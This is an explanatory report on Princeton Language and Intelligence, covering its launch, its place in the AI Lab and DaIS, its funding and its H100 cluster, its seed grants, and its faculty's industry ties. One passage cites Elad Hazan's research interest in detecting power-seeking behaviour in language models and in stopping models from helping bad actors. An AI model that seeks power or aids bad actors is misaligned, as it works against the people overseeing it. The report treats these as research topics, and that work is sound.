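# Princeton Language and Intelligence: funding, governance and people

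## What is Princeton Language and Intelligence, and who runs it?

Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) is a research initiative at Princeton University. Its members study large AI models, chiefly large language models like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Princeton launched PLI in September 2023 with the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora as its director. PLI became part of the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (the AI Lab) in autumn 2024 and of a new academic unit called Data and Intelligent Systems (DaIS) in 2026.

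PLI started with three aims, according to a 2023 Daily Princetonian article that cited the initiative's website: to understand how large AI models work, to help scholars in other fields use them in research and teaching, and to study the social and ethical effects of AI while developing "methods to avert any harms". The Daily Princetonian is the university's student newspaper. A recruitment profile, *Princeton University, Language and Intelligence*, adds a commitment to keep AI expertise "in the public sphere" and states that the member faculty come from more than a dozen departments across the sciences, humanities, social sciences and engineering.

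That commitment reflected a worry that companies would neglect some research. Jennifer Rexford, a computer scientist and Princeton's provost (its chief academic officer), told the newspaper that a major part of PLI's mission was to take up questions in which companies have little reason to invest heavily, such as humanities projects and the proper ways to evaluate and govern language models. In Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024), Arora described a choice between closed commercial models, whose details outsiders cannot see, and fully open ones that were not very good. He wanted Princeton to lead in open-source models, and PLI took on building smaller models for narrower purposes.

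Arora gave The Daily Princetonian an example of the second aim, use in other disciplines. A scholar might want to sort the passages in a body of text by a feature that a keyword search cannot catch. Using ChatGPT would probably cost more than running the job on Princeton's own machines, and giving proprietary text to an outside company might not count as fair use. A local model could avoid both problems, though Arora said the legal question still needed looking into.

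The wording of the aims has changed slightly since. Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer II* (2026), a job advertisement from January, listed two lines of research for PLI: the design, evaluation, safety and understanding of large models, and their impact on society and the world. It did not list use in other disciplines separately. Princeton University's *Associate Research Scholar* (2026), an advertisement for a research scientist ten weeks later, included it again, so the omission was probably a matter of drafting.

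### The year before the launch

Arora and Rexford told The Daily Princetonian that PLI took about a year to go from first idea to formal launch. ChatGPT came out during that period, in November 2022, and the sudden popularity of chatbots sped up the work.

The university's trustees heard about the plan at their March 2023 meeting, where Arora gave one of several presentations on AI. Rexford later said the purpose was to show the board how the university was thinking about AI, and to "float by them the idea" that such a fast-moving field called for a different approach and a considered position relative to industry. She had chaired the computer science department and became provost that March. Two colleagues, Arora and Meredith Martin, who directs Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, suggested to the newspaper that Rexford had probably been pivotal in winning the board's approval. The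 newspaper did not report the date of the approval or its terms.

PLI launched on the afternoon of Tuesday 26 September 2023 in McCosh Hall, a lecture building on the Princeton campus. According to the listing, Princeton University's *AI@Princeton* (2023), Rexford was to open the event and more than a dozen faculty members were to give short talks on how large models work, what AI does to society and how scholars can use it in research. The speakers' fields ranged from computer science to classics. Only people with a university identity card could sit in the hall, but anyone could watch the live stream. Fuller-Wright's *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models* dates the announcement of PLI to October 2023, but September is the better date because the same article quotes Rexford speaking at the kickoff on 26 September.

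### From a stand-alone initiative to a part of DaIS

In its first year, PLI was a standalone initiative led by Arora. Rexford said in Princeton University's 2024 account that the university was starting research projects under groups of faculty from several disciplines, without the logistical barriers that usually slow universities down. PLI was one of four such initiatives. Princeton Precision Health, which applies AI to medicine and health policy, had begun in May 2022. AI for Accelerating Invention, on engineering and design, and Natural and Artificial Minds, on the links between human and machine intelligence, were about to start. Princeton described no layer of management between these initiatives and the provost, but it did not specify a reporting line either.

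The AI Lab added that layer in autumn 2024. Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science, became its director, and Olga Russakovsky, a computer vision researcher, became its associate director. Liu's *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence* described an executive committee under them, made up of the leaders of the AI Lab's own research projects and representatives of existing Princeton centres and programmes whose work involves AI. Arora, as head of PLI, would have qualified for a seat, as would the heads of the other two initiatives that the AI Lab took in. Those heads include Mengdi Wang, who by Wang's own account is a founding co-director of the invention initiative, and Tania Lombrozo, whom PhilPeople's *Tania Lombrozo* lists as co-director of Natural and Artificial Minds. Liu did not name Precision Health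 among the initiatives.

The change also moved some practical work from PLI to the AI Lab. The lab's initiatives were to share staff for events, grants, communications and industry relations, as well as software engineers, data scientists and a programme for postdoctoral fellows. The lab also offered seed grants, small internal awards that let faculty start a project, to researchers across the campus, including those outside the initiatives.

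The AI Lab came with a rule about how long its initiatives should last. Liu said each was to be the "academic equivalent of a start-up" and gave four possible futures for one: it could expand into something larger, merge into an existing unit, become self-sustaining, or give way to a different initiative as the field changed. Liu did not list continuing indefinitely at the same size on the university's money. Rexford had already said in 2023 that lasting dependence on central support would be a failure.

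So PLI has no promise of permanence, and the rule is loose enough that PLI could end in several ways. Princeton set no timetable and didn't say what tests an initiative must pass or who applies them. The best clue to the university's expectations is its hiring. The research scientist's post that Princeton advertised in March 2026 runs for three years from 1 September 2026, and the software engineer's post also has a three-year term, with renewal dependent on performance and funding. Princeton evidently expected PLI to have work for these people until about 2029. The posts don't commit it to keeping PLI going, since a university can move employees to other work or let their contracts run out.

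The AI Lab was the first body to change under this way of thinking. Princeton set up DaIS in April 2026, several months before it publicised the new unit. When the faculty voted on 11 May to move the undergraduate minor in statistics and machine learning to DaIS, The Daily Princetonian reported that the unit had begun the month before (*Faculty approve new design minor, quantitative economics track at faculty meeting*, 2026). By July, some faculty members were complaining of little transparency or consultation over the merger, and Edward Freeland, the university's survey research director, had lost his job when Princeton merged his centre into the new structure (The Daily Princetonian, *New data and AI unit quietly absorbs five research units*, 2026). It is not known whether anyone at PLI shared the complaint.

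The formal announcement followed on 1 September 2026, in Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026). Griffiths now directs DaIS jointly with Arthur Spirling, a professor of politics. DaIS has two parts, which Princeton calls pillars. Princeton AI grew out of the AI Lab and contains PLI and the other research initiatives. Princeton Statistics and Data Science grew out of the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning and includes an institute for computational science, an initiative for data-driven social science and the services that the Survey Research Center used to offer.

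This changes PLI less than it may seem to. Griffiths led its parent body before September and now co-leads it, and PLI kept its name and its place among the AI initiatives. However, the leaders above PLI are now responsible for statistics, data services and teaching as well as AI. Griffiths and Spirling said they intended DaIS to evolve with the field. That is similar in intent to the 2024 start-up rule, though it is unclear whether the rule still applies as written.

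This structure may still change. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton considers AI and data science-focused ‘evolution’ for ORFE department, specifics unclear* (2026), a new faculty committee is considering how to strengthen Princeton's work in AI and data science. Discussion has centred on the department of operations research and financial engineering (ORFE), but the committee's brief is so wide that its proposals could well affect DaIS.

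### Two new neighbours

Along with DaIS, Princeton announced two further initiatives for autumn 2026, and both cover ground that PLI had claimed from the start.

Elad Hazan, a professor of computer science who also heads a Google DeepMind laboratory in Princeton, leads AI Alignment and Safety. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend. In Princeton University's 2024 account, Hazan said his questions include how to stop language models from helping bad actors or spreading disinformation, and how to detect power-seeking behaviour in models. In *Elad Hazan*, a short profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, he wrote that people would find it very hard to compete with a superior intelligence but might be able to design mechanisms that make it aligned. His approach is regret minimisation in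 games, a branch of learning theory in which a player adjusts its choices so that, over many rounds, it does nearly as well as if it had known the best single strategy in advance.

Janet Vertesi, a sociologist, and Matt Jones, a historian, lead the Princeton Societal AI initiative. In September, Vertesi spoke of growing the project and described an existing team of humanists, social scientists and computer scientists from several departments. The AI Lab had also recruited in this area through the Center for Digital Humanities' *Applications open for AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows*, which advertised fellowships under the heading "societal AI". The AI Lab would appoint each fellow, and the Center would host them as an affiliate.

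No public source shows that Princeton has taken safety away from PLI and given it to Hazan. The university presented the two initiatives as additions to the three already running and did not mention any transfer of people, money or projects. PLI's own record on safety is also fairly continuous. In March 2024, Malladi announced an online seminar on AI alignment and safety, and the organisers planned to post the recordings on PLI's YouTube channel. Safety was still part of the first of PLI's two research lines in January 2026, and an undated university profile, *Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI)*, lists the safety, policy and ethics of AI among PLI's subjects.

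The dated evidence, however, all comes from before September 2026. Both research lines that Princeton gave PLI in January now overlap with other initiatives, safety with Hazan's and social impact with Vertesi and Jones's. Some division of labour seems likely in time, if only because the same faculty cannot build everything twice, but Princeton has not said how the work will be divided.

### Who holds the posts

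Arora is very probably still director of PLI in late 2026, since there is no sign of a successor, but no dated confirmation is available from after the launch of DaIS. He was the first director in 2023 and held the post in March 2024. The latest firmly dated confirmation is from 22 May 2025, when Princeton University introduced him as director at a webinar. A speaker biography, Yale FDS's *Sanjeev Arora*, gives him the same title and was online in April 2026, but it is undated, and organisers often reuse old biographies. When Princeton listed the DaIS initiatives in September, it named leaders for the two new ones but not for PLI.

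The evidence for the role of Danqi Chen, a computer scientist who works on language models, is more recent. Her personal page, *Danqi Chen*, describes her as "an associate director" of PLI. The page listed that role in October 2026, and it refers in the past tense to the 2025–26 academic year, which she spent at an AI company. Her use of "an" means there could be other associate directors.

| Post | Holder | Latest evidence |
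|---|---|---|
| Director, PLI | Sanjeev Arora | Princeton University, May 2025; Yale FDS, undated, online April 2026 |
| Associate director, PLI | Danqi Chen | Chen, October 2026 |
| Co-directors, DaIS | Tom Griffiths and Arthur Spirling | Princeton University, September 2026 |
| Leader, AI Alignment and Safety | Elad Hazan | Princeton University, September 2026 |
| Leaders, Princeton Societal AI | Janet Vertesi and Matt Jones | Princeton University, September 2026 |

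### Who decides on money, staff and computing time

A list of office-holders does not settle who can spend PLI's money or choose its staff, and on this the public record is thin.

Hiring is the best documented of the three. Princeton University stated that the research scientist's appointment would go through the AI Lab, and that any teaching would need approval from the Office of the Dean of the Faculty. The advertisement listed the AI Lab under that office. The software engineer's post was in the university's Research Computing department. So in these two cases at least, PLI does not formally employ the people who work for it. It is unclear from the advertisements who picks the candidates. The scientist's job began on the day Princeton announced DaIS, so it is also unclear whether such appointments now go through DaIS.

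Arora announced a computing budget at the launch, and Princeton has acknowledged using its endowment, but no public document gives PLI's annual budget or names the person who approves its spending. Liu described the membership of the AI Lab's executive committee but not its powers, so even for that period it is unclear whether the committee divided funds among the initiatives or only advised Griffiths.

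PLI seems to have lost some formal control over computing time, which matters as much as money to people who train large models. In 2023 Princeton presented the purchase of a large computer cluster as part of PLI, and Arora spoke of it as the initiative's own. A later advertisement for PLI fellows, Princeton University's *AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows*, calls the 300-chip machine the "AI Lab GPU cluster" and promises the fellows access to it. PLI's researchers can use the cluster, but Princeton has published no rule for dividing its hours between them and other users.

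## Who pays for PLI?

Princeton University is the only documented source of PLI's money. Philanthropic funders have given grants to individual Princeton professors who study language models or AI safety. Microsoft and the cloud-computing company CoreWeave have joined New Jersey and the university in backing an AI centre near the campus. There is no public evidence that any of this outside money goes into PLI's budget, so counting it as PLI's would make the institute look much richer than it probably is.

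Princeton has not published an itemised budget for PLI, so what it costs each year and how the spending splits between people and computers are not publicly known. The only sum anyone seems to have attached to PLI by name is the $10 million for computing that Arora announced at the launch.

### What the university pays for

In 2024 Princeton University said that its AI initiatives, PLI and three others, had "significant funding from the University endowment", but it gave no amount for any of them. It also listed what it was paying for, both to start the initiatives and to support AI research elsewhere on campus: research grants for faculty, 300 Nvidia H100 chips, data storage, and the salaries of postdocs, software engineers and data scientists. Only part of this spending is for PLI, and Princeton hasn't said how much.

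According to Fuller-Wright, PLI itself would enable the university to buy the computer cluster and would fund a group of postdoctoral fellows, research scientists and engineers. In early 2026, Princeton was still advertising for a research scientist and a software engineer to work on PLI, so it evidently meant to keep spending on staff.

According to The Daily Princetonian, Arora told the launch audience that PLI would soon have access to a $10 million computing budget. The newspaper did not report how many years the budget covered, or whether it was for buying machines, running them or both. PLI was trying to buy H100s at the time, and Princeton later called the purchase a "multimillion-dollar investment", so much of the budget probably went on the cluster. No source confirms this, but adding the price of the cluster to the $10 million may count the same money twice.

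The endowment may not have covered the whole purchase. *Princeton University acquires 300 strong Nvidia H100 GPU cluster*, a trade-press article from Data Center Dynamics, says the endowment "primarily" financed the chips but names no other payer. Any remainder could have come from another university account, a gift or a grant.

### What the chips are for, and who can use them

Nvidia's H100 is a processor for AI work, and training a large model takes many of them linked together. H100s were very hard to get in autumn 2023. Arora told The Daily Princetonian that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had already sold all the H100s it would make in the next year. Princeton had its cluster by April 2024, when Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Photo* (2024) showed the racks at the university's High-Performance Computing Research Center. The magazine said the cluster was for larger projects through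 PLI.

The cluster is mainly for studying how large language models work. Researchers with their own machines can inspect an open model and change how it is trained, which they usually can't do with a company's closed one. Danqi Chen, PLI's associate director, told Data Center Dynamics that the cluster would also support fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Chen wanted academics to "chart their own course in AI" instead of following companies.

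Princeton expected the cluster to be one of the largest at any university, but 300 chips are far too few to train a rival to the leading companies' best models. That limit fits PLI's interest in smaller models. Rexford argued in Princeton University's 2024 account that research on small models could help stop a few companies from gaining exclusive control of the technology. Arora called universities "disinterested parties" that could help society and government understand AI. The claim of disinterest is easier to defend with university funding than with company funding.

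Data Center Dynamics reported that the H100 cluster would support other projects as well as PLI's. *The Della cluster and the PLI partition*, an undated user guide, tells researchers to request time on the PLI partitions through a form and, if approved, to submit their jobs under an assigned account. The guide places these partitions on Della, a general Princeton cluster that astrophysicists, genomics researchers and the university's computing staff originally bought together. Data Center Dynamics described Della and the H100s as separate machines, so Princeton may have joined them later.

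The cluster is also ageing. Nvidia has released faster chips since 2024, and Princeton will have to spend again if it wants PLI to keep up. Some help may come from a shared state supercomputer that Governor Mikie Sherrill announced in October 2026. According to *Sherrill Launches $125 Million New Jersey Supercomputer Initiative* (2026), Nvidia's co-founder Chris Malachowsky and Melody Malachowsky are giving $75 million of their own money, and the state and the IT company SHI International are each putting in $25 million. The project's backers expect it to double the combined supercomputing capacity of New Jersey's research universities. Princeton is one of eight universities taking part, and each plans to pay towards the project every year.

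### Seed grants

PLI gives some of the university's money to faculty as seed grants. It announced the first round in early 2024, funding 14 projects that use large language models. According to Data Center Dynamics, the teams came from fields including neuroscience, economics and Near Eastern studies.

*CDH Postdocs Among PLI Seed Grant Awardees* (2024), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, described three of the projects. Happy Buzaaba and the linguist Christiane Fellbaum planned high-quality datasets for eleven African languages, including Igbo and Wolof, which had little well-annotated text for training language models. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin wanted to bring computer scientists and humanists together to work out what "literary style" means when a machine can produce it. Christine Roughan joined the historians Helmut Reimitz and Marina Rustow to build tools that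 turn handwritten manuscripts into searchable text.

Buzaaba's project has the best-documented results. By February 2026 he was an associate research scholar at PLI and had released three African language models with his colleagues. Princeton University's *AI and the humanities* (2026) called them the best of their kind on standard tests. He and Fellbaum were also building treebanks, collections of sentences marked up with their grammatical structure, so that a model could learn more from less text. This is close to the kind of work PLI promised in 2023, which is useful to scholars and speakers of these languages but might not bring a company much profit.

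The AI Lab has offered seed grants of its own since autumn 2024. *Princeton AI Lab Awards 18 Seed Grants for Cross-Disciplinary Research* (Cummings, 2026), published on the website of a company that sells grant-writing software, reported a round of 18 awards in March 2026. The amounts are not fully public. We can learn little about PLI from the rise from 14 awards to 18, since the AI Lab funds AI research of all kinds and the size of the grants may have changed.

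### Rexford's flywheel

Princeton did not intend to pay for PLI indefinitely. Rexford told The Daily Princetonian in 2023 that government funding is hard to get "when a project is at such an early stage", and that the university's support was a way of "getting a flywheel going". She argued that central money would start projects and let the university see which ones work. Those projects could then seek funding from federal agencies and foundations, presumably with early results to show. If they succeeded, PLI would become self-sustaining, one of the outcomes that the AI Lab's start-up rule later set out for its initiatives.

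Three years after PLI's launch, no gift or federal award to it by name has become public. In October 2024 Griffiths said that the AI Lab was trying to secure more money from different sources for its research initiatives, as Liu reported, but he named no funder.

The 18 seed grants are university money, and they also don't show whether any outside funding followed. Cummings presented such awards as a first step toward federal funding, in which a small internal grant pays for a trial that strengthens a later application. This applies Rexford's reasoning to single projects.

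In July 2026 four Princeton faculty members, Hantao Ji, Egemen Kolemen, Josh Atkinson and Jürgen Hackl, won grants under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI. Princeton University's *Princeton researchers awarded Genesis Mission grants from Department of Energy* (2026) describes them as awards to these researchers, so it is not evidence of federal support for PLI.

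Natural and Artificial Minds, one of PLI's sister initiatives, has a closer link to outside money. Templeton World Charity Foundation describes a Princeton research hub that will draw on the initiative and on the AI Lab. The hub is part of the foundation's programme on the many forms that intelligence takes, and is meant to get long-term support from the National Science Foundation and philanthropic foundations. This resembles what Rexford had in mind, but the AI Lab is lending its resources to the hub, and it is unclear whether it gets any money in return.

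The missing evidence should not count too heavily against PLI. Research grants normally name a professor as the person responsible, so a grant could pay for work that PLI's members regard as PLI research without mentioning PLI. Three years is also a short time to build a new programme and win large awards for it. Still, Princeton would very likely have announced a major gift to PLI.

### Grants to individual professors

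Outside money is much easier to find for individual professors. The main documented funder is Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a US grantmaker that funds research on risks from advanced AI. Its own pages describe grants for two of Hazan's students and for Jason Lee's research. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* (2026), a third-party copy of the funder's record, gives the amount of the grant for Karthik Narasimhan, a computer scientist whom Princeton credits as a co-inventor of GPT. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation co-founded by Wendy Schmidt, has funded Peter Henderson, who works on computer science and public policy. Princeton's announcement, *Peter Henderson receives grant from Schmidt Sciences to accelerate humanities research* (Saxon, 2026), gives the details of that award.

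| Grant for | Amount | Date | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki |
| Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, students of Elad Hazan | $500,000 over four years | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Lee | $100,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Peter Henderson | $500,000 over three years | Announced February 2026 | Schmidt Sciences, according to Saxon |

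Narasimhan's grant is for a benchmark of how well AI agents do software engineering. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. The money came through a call for projects that test agents on "consequential real-world tasks". Lee's smaller grant supports theory and experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people struggle to check.

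Open Philanthropy's grant for Hazan's students, Sun and Chen, was partly meant to help them explore a move from optimisation algorithms into AI alignment. It paid for course development, teaching and research. A funder can shape a university's research this way without giving anything to its AI initiative, because students who change subject may stay in the new field for years.

Henderson's team will build open AI tools for searching large collections of cases, statutes, oral arguments and historical documents. The researchers then want to trace how new legal ideas spread and how judges' ways of reading statutes change. The project is unrelated to catastrophic risk. One of his co-investigators, Deborah Pearlstein, directs Princeton's programme in law and public policy.

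Open Philanthropy also recommended $863,143 for Arvind Narayanan to develop a benchmark of how well AI systems do AI research and development. The table omits this grant because his membership of PLI is unconfirmed. Princeton's 2024 account described him as director of the Center for Information Technology Policy, a separate body. The table is probably incomplete anyway, since professors in this field often hold several grants at once.

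None of these grants is part of PLI's budget. Each funder gave the money to Princeton for a particular project or particular people, and none of the descriptions names PLI as the recipient. Arora presumably could not spend Narasimhan's benchmark money on chips or on a fellow in another field. The professors could also have applied if PLI had never existed. Narasimhan's grant came only eight months after the launch, probably too soon for PLI to have made much difference to it. PLI may still gain indirectly, for example when its researchers use a benchmark that someone else's grant paid for.

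Meredith Martin's case comes closest to Rexford's flywheel. She shared one of PLI's first seed grants in 2024, and two years later, according to Saxon, she was part of an international team that won money from the same Schmidt Sciences programme as Henderson. Her seed project was about literary style, and her part of the new one is about form, rhyme and metre in English verse. Because the subjects are close, the seed grant may well have helped, but no source says that it did. Martin had also directed the Center for Digital Humanities since before PLI began, so she already had a track record. Either way, the new grant won't pay for PLI's cluster or its staff.

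### Microsoft, CoreWeave and the New Jersey AI Hub

There is no public evidence that any company funds PLI. Some Princeton professors have jobs at AI companies, but their salaries from those companies are not income for PLI. The large corporate sums that people may associate with AI at Princeton are for the NJ AI Hub, a centre for start-ups, applied research and job training in nearby West Windsor.

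Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, and Phil Murphy, then governor of New Jersey, announced plans for the Hub in December 2023. Microsoft and CoreWeave joined as founding partners in January 2025, and the Hub opened that March in space that Princeton provides. Microsoft (2025) stated that the two companies, the university and the New Jersey Economic Development Authority (NJEDA), a state agency, together expected to invest more than $72 million. This money is for the Hub, not PLI, and includes a nonbinding state commitment of up to $25 million. If the state pays the full amount, the other three partners would have to contribute about $47 million between them, but they have not said how they will divide it.

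It is also unclear how firm the commitment is. Microsoft's announcement in January used the word "expect". Two months later, Princeton University's *Founding partners unveil NJ AI Hub as center for innovation* (2025) said the partners had "pledged" the money. Neither announcement gave a payment schedule.

The companies' contributions are a little clearer. Microsoft brought in TechSpark, its programme for creating local jobs and teaching technology skills, so at least part of its contribution is expertise rather than cash. Part of CoreWeave's money goes to a fund that buys shares in start-ups. NJEDA (2025) put the fund at $20 million, half from the state agency and half from CoreWeave and affiliated investors, so CoreWeave's own share could be well under $10 million. The Daily Princetonian's *NJ AI Hub marks first anniversary with inaugural startup cohort* (2026) reported that by July 2026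 the Hub had an accelerator programme that was giving 14 start-ups weekly workshops and introductions to companies over 12 weeks.

The companies and the university have personal links. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, is a Princeton trustee, and Corey Sanders, a senior vice president at CoreWeave, was a visiting lecturer in the computer science department when the Hub opened. Some alumni have worried about the partnership. After *In Short* (Tomlinson and Bonette, 2025) covered the Hub in the alumni magazine, William August, of the class of 1976, wrote in to urge caution. He accepted that AI would bring real benefits but feared that work with companies might displace careful thought about AI's harms, and he wanted Princeton to put academic work first.

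Money from the Hub could still eventually reach Princeton's researchers, because the partners plan to involve New Jersey's research universities in applied AI. But Microsoft described that part of the programme as a way to help companies use AI in industries such as life sciences, clean energy and telecommunications. PLI's research on how language models work would not fit that purpose well, and its members would probably have a better chance of getting funding from a federal agency or a foundation.

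## Which faculty belong to PLI, and what ties do they have to AI companies?

PLI's professors hold their posts in academic departments and are affiliated with PLI as well. The best known are computer scientists, and some have worked for AI companies while keeping their Princeton posts. Danqi Chen spent the 2025–26 academic year at an AI start-up, and Karthik Narasimhan became head of research at another company. Elad Hazan, the head of Princeton's new safety initiative, also directs a Google laboratory. These jobs are relevant to PLI's standing because Arora has presented universities as "disinterested parties" that can help society manage AI.

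### What membership means

According to her own page, Chen is an associate professor of computer science at Princeton, co-leads the university's natural language processing research group, and is an associate director of PLI. Her professorship is in the computer science department, and her PLI role is in addition to it.

Research staff, by contrast, can hold their position at PLI and have affiliations elsewhere on campus. Happy Buzaaba, who builds language models for African languages, is an associate research scholar at PLI. Princeton University lists four other campus affiliations for him, including the Center for Digital Humanities and the Africa World Initiative.

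Some professors are probably much more involved than others. In an advertisement for postdoctoral fellows, Princeton University mentioned a "core PLI team" that includes faculty and research fellows, which suggests that there are other members who do less. It is hard to check how many. The recruitment profile *Princeton University, Language and Intelligence* gives a figure of more than a dozen departments but no names, and Princeton University names nobody in its own short profile of PLI.

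The safest evidence that a professor belongs to PLI is a statement from Princeton or the professor that connects them with PLI by name. Speaking at PLI's launch or winning one of its seed grants doesn't make someone a member. Princeton University's engineering school has an undated list of faculty who work on AI, but it includes civil and aerospace engineers and is not a list of PLI's members.

### The computer scientists and engineers

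By that standard, the clearest cases are Arora, Chen and Narasimhan, the three researchers Princeton University named in 2024 when it described the expertise in language models that PLI draws on.

Arora came to AI from theoretical computer science. He leads work on the mathematics underlying large language models. According to his profile on Princeton's computer science website, he seeks understanding that will "enable better and safer AI". Engineers can often build a model that works without knowing why, which makes it hard to predict when it will fail. This kind of theory is meant to help explain why models work.

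Chen works on building and training language models, and co-developed RoBERTa, an influential early language model. The doctoral theses she lists in *Lab* suggest what her group works on now. They include work on choosing better training data, on models that look up information from outside sources, and on finding the algorithms that a trained model has learned. Mengzhou Xia's 2025 thesis was about training open language models with a better trade-off between goals such as quality and cost, which closely matches PLI's aim of making open models good enough for academics to rely on.

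Narasimhan was a visiting researcher at OpenAI in 2017–18, where he worked on the first GPT model. In *Karthik Narasimhan*, a profile on the website of the AI company Snorkel AI, he says GPT introduced the idea of solving language tasks by predicting tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. He joined Princeton in 2018 and has since worked mostly on agents. His 2022 project ReAct got language models to alternate between reasoning about a task and acting on it, and his 2023 benchmark SWE-bench tests how well agents do software engineering.

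His recent work also touches on safety. The dblp bibliography page *Karthik Narasimhan* lists him as a co-author of *RLHF Deciphered* (2026), a critical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. According to Schmidt Sciences' page *Karthik Narasimhan*, he is also designing benchmarks and metrics under its AI Safety Science programme.

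Peter Henderson's link to PLI is less direct, though his research fits its interest in safety and policy. He and Chen jointly supervise a doctoral student, Lucy He. Henderson works on both computer science and law, and he co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026) with 16 others. In that paper, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) divide alignment into the problems of specifying how an AI system should act and making sure that it does. They argue that researchers have generally overlooked law as a source of help with both.

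Henderson also taught Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), a graduate seminar on AI safety and alignment in which students debated research papers in panels, usually with one presenter, two critics and two defenders. Critics who found an experiment unconvincing had to say which experiment was missing. The rest of the class scored each paper before and after the debate.

Hazan specialises in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best settings for a system, and his *Bio and CV* lists AdaGrad among his main results. Training a neural network means correcting millions of internal numbers in small steps, and AdaGrad adapts the step size for each number according to its past corrections. His alignment work is newer. Princeton University announced his safety initiative in September 2026, presenting it as separate from PLI, and did not mention whether he belonged to both.

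Chi Jin and Prateek Mittal are in the department of electrical and computer engineering, while the others are in computer science. Jin studies machine learning theory, including reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and game theory. Both are on the engineering school's AI list, but that alone is weak evidence that either belongs to PLI.

Jason Lee may well have left Princeton. He was an associate professor in the same department as Jin and Mittal, and Open Philanthropy funded his research on supervising AI systems. He is missing from the engineering school's list, although his work on the foundations of deep learning would qualify him for it. The list is undated and may be incomplete, but without newer evidence he should not be counted among PLI's current faculty.

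### Scholars outside engineering

PLI's members in the humanities and social sciences are much harder to identify. Buzaaba has the clearest PLI title of anyone working with humanists, but he is a research scholar, not a professor. He became interested in neglected languages in 2015, when he moved to Japan for his doctorate without speaking Japanese. He relied on translation apps and wondered what would happen to someone in his position whose own language had no such technology.

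Other humanists work with PLI's people, though there is no public sign that they have joined. Barbara Graziosi, a professor of classics, leads the Logion Project, which uses a language model to suggest several ways to fill each gap in a damaged Greek text and leaves the choice to the scholar. A student proposed the idea to her before ChatGPT came out. Graziosi and Narasimhan co-wrote a 2025 paper, listed by Princeton University, that presents a dataset of errors in premodern Greek and first results for detecting them. PLI promised this kind of partnership at its launch, but this one could just as well have come about because the two professors knew each other.

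Sharing PLI's research interests does not show that someone is a member either. Paul Vierthaler, who teaches Chinese literature and data science, trains specialised language models on premodern Chinese books. He told Princeton University that humanists are moving towards smaller models made for particular purposes, which is also one of PLI's goals. Princeton did not connect his work with PLI.

Humanists may need PLI less because they already have somewhere else to go. The Daily Princetonian (2023) noted that PLI's objectives were close to those of three older centers, the Center for Digital Humanities, the Center for Information Technology Policy and the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning. Meredith Martin, who directs the Center for Digital Humanities, told the newspaper that PLI would do good if it recruited and kept faculty with a variety of approaches, "not just full steam ahead",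 including people who might rethink how to evaluate AI. Three years later, there is too little public information about PLI's membership to tell whether it has done so.

### Jobs at AI companies

The company posts of Chen, Narasimhan and Hazan are easier to document, because they or their employers have published them.

| Professor | Company | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danqi Chen | Thinking Machines Lab | Member of technical staff | 2025–26 academic year |
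| Danqi Chen | Facebook AI Research and Google DeepMind | Research scientist | Before 2025; exact dates unconfirmed |
| Karthik Narasimhan | Sierra | Head of research | Listed in December 2025 and April 2026 |
| Karthik Narasimhan | OpenAI | Visiting research scientist | 2017–18 |
| Elad Hazan | Google DeepMind Princeton | Director | In post by 2024 and still in September 2026 |
| Elad Hazan | In8 | Founder | From mid-2017 until the team joined Google |

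Chen's year at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, seems to be over, since she wrote about it in the past tense in October 2026. It is unclear whether she continued her PLI duties while she was away.

Narasimhan's position is less certain. His leave from Princeton had begun by February 2025, when the university's page *Karthik Narasimhan* listed him as "on leave". In December 2025 his own page, *Karthik R. Narasimhan*, said he was "on sabbatical" from Princeton and head of research at Sierra, which sells AI systems that companies use to deal with their customers. Sierra's *Karthik Narasimhan*, an undated page that was online in April 2026, gives him the same title and also calls him a Princeton professor. By July 2026 the "on leave" note was gone from Princeton's page. He may therefore be back at Princeton, but nothing shows that he has left Sierra, so he could be working at both.

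Hazan's link with Google grew out of In8, a company he founded in mid-2017 with another computer scientist, Jacob Abernethy, according to Princeton University's *Teaching Machines to Learn by Themselves*. In8 was based on research Hazan had done at Princeton. It worked on predicting how things change over time, such as where people in a street scene will move next, and on training neural networks faster. Hazan and members of the team later made a deal to join Google. By March 2025 he was describing himself as co-founder and director of Google AI Princeton, evidently an older name for the laboratory that Princeton calls Google DeepMind Princeton.

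Several of In8's staff were Princeton graduate students. The team in summer 2017 also included Xinyi Chen, who had just graduated. She is very likely the Xinyi Chen who later, as one of Hazan's doctoral students, shared the Open Philanthropy grant to explore a move into alignment. If so, she worked at Hazan's company before receiving philanthropic funding to study AI safety under him. This is not improper, but it shows how business, teaching and safety research can overlap in a small group.

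Companies also hire the people PLI's faculty train. All six students who finished doctorates in Chen's group between 2024 and 2026 are now at companies: two at Meta and one each at OpenAI, Apple, Cursor and Engram. Two of the six, Xia and Tianyu Gao, have also accepted university posts but have not yet started them. A current doctoral student, Howard Yen, is on leave at Anthropic.

### Is "disinterested" the right word?

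In 2024, Arora argued that expertise in AI should be "out in the open". He used the phrase "disinterested party", meaning one with no personal stake in the outcome, about universities rather than individual professors. PLI's reliance on university money supports his case.

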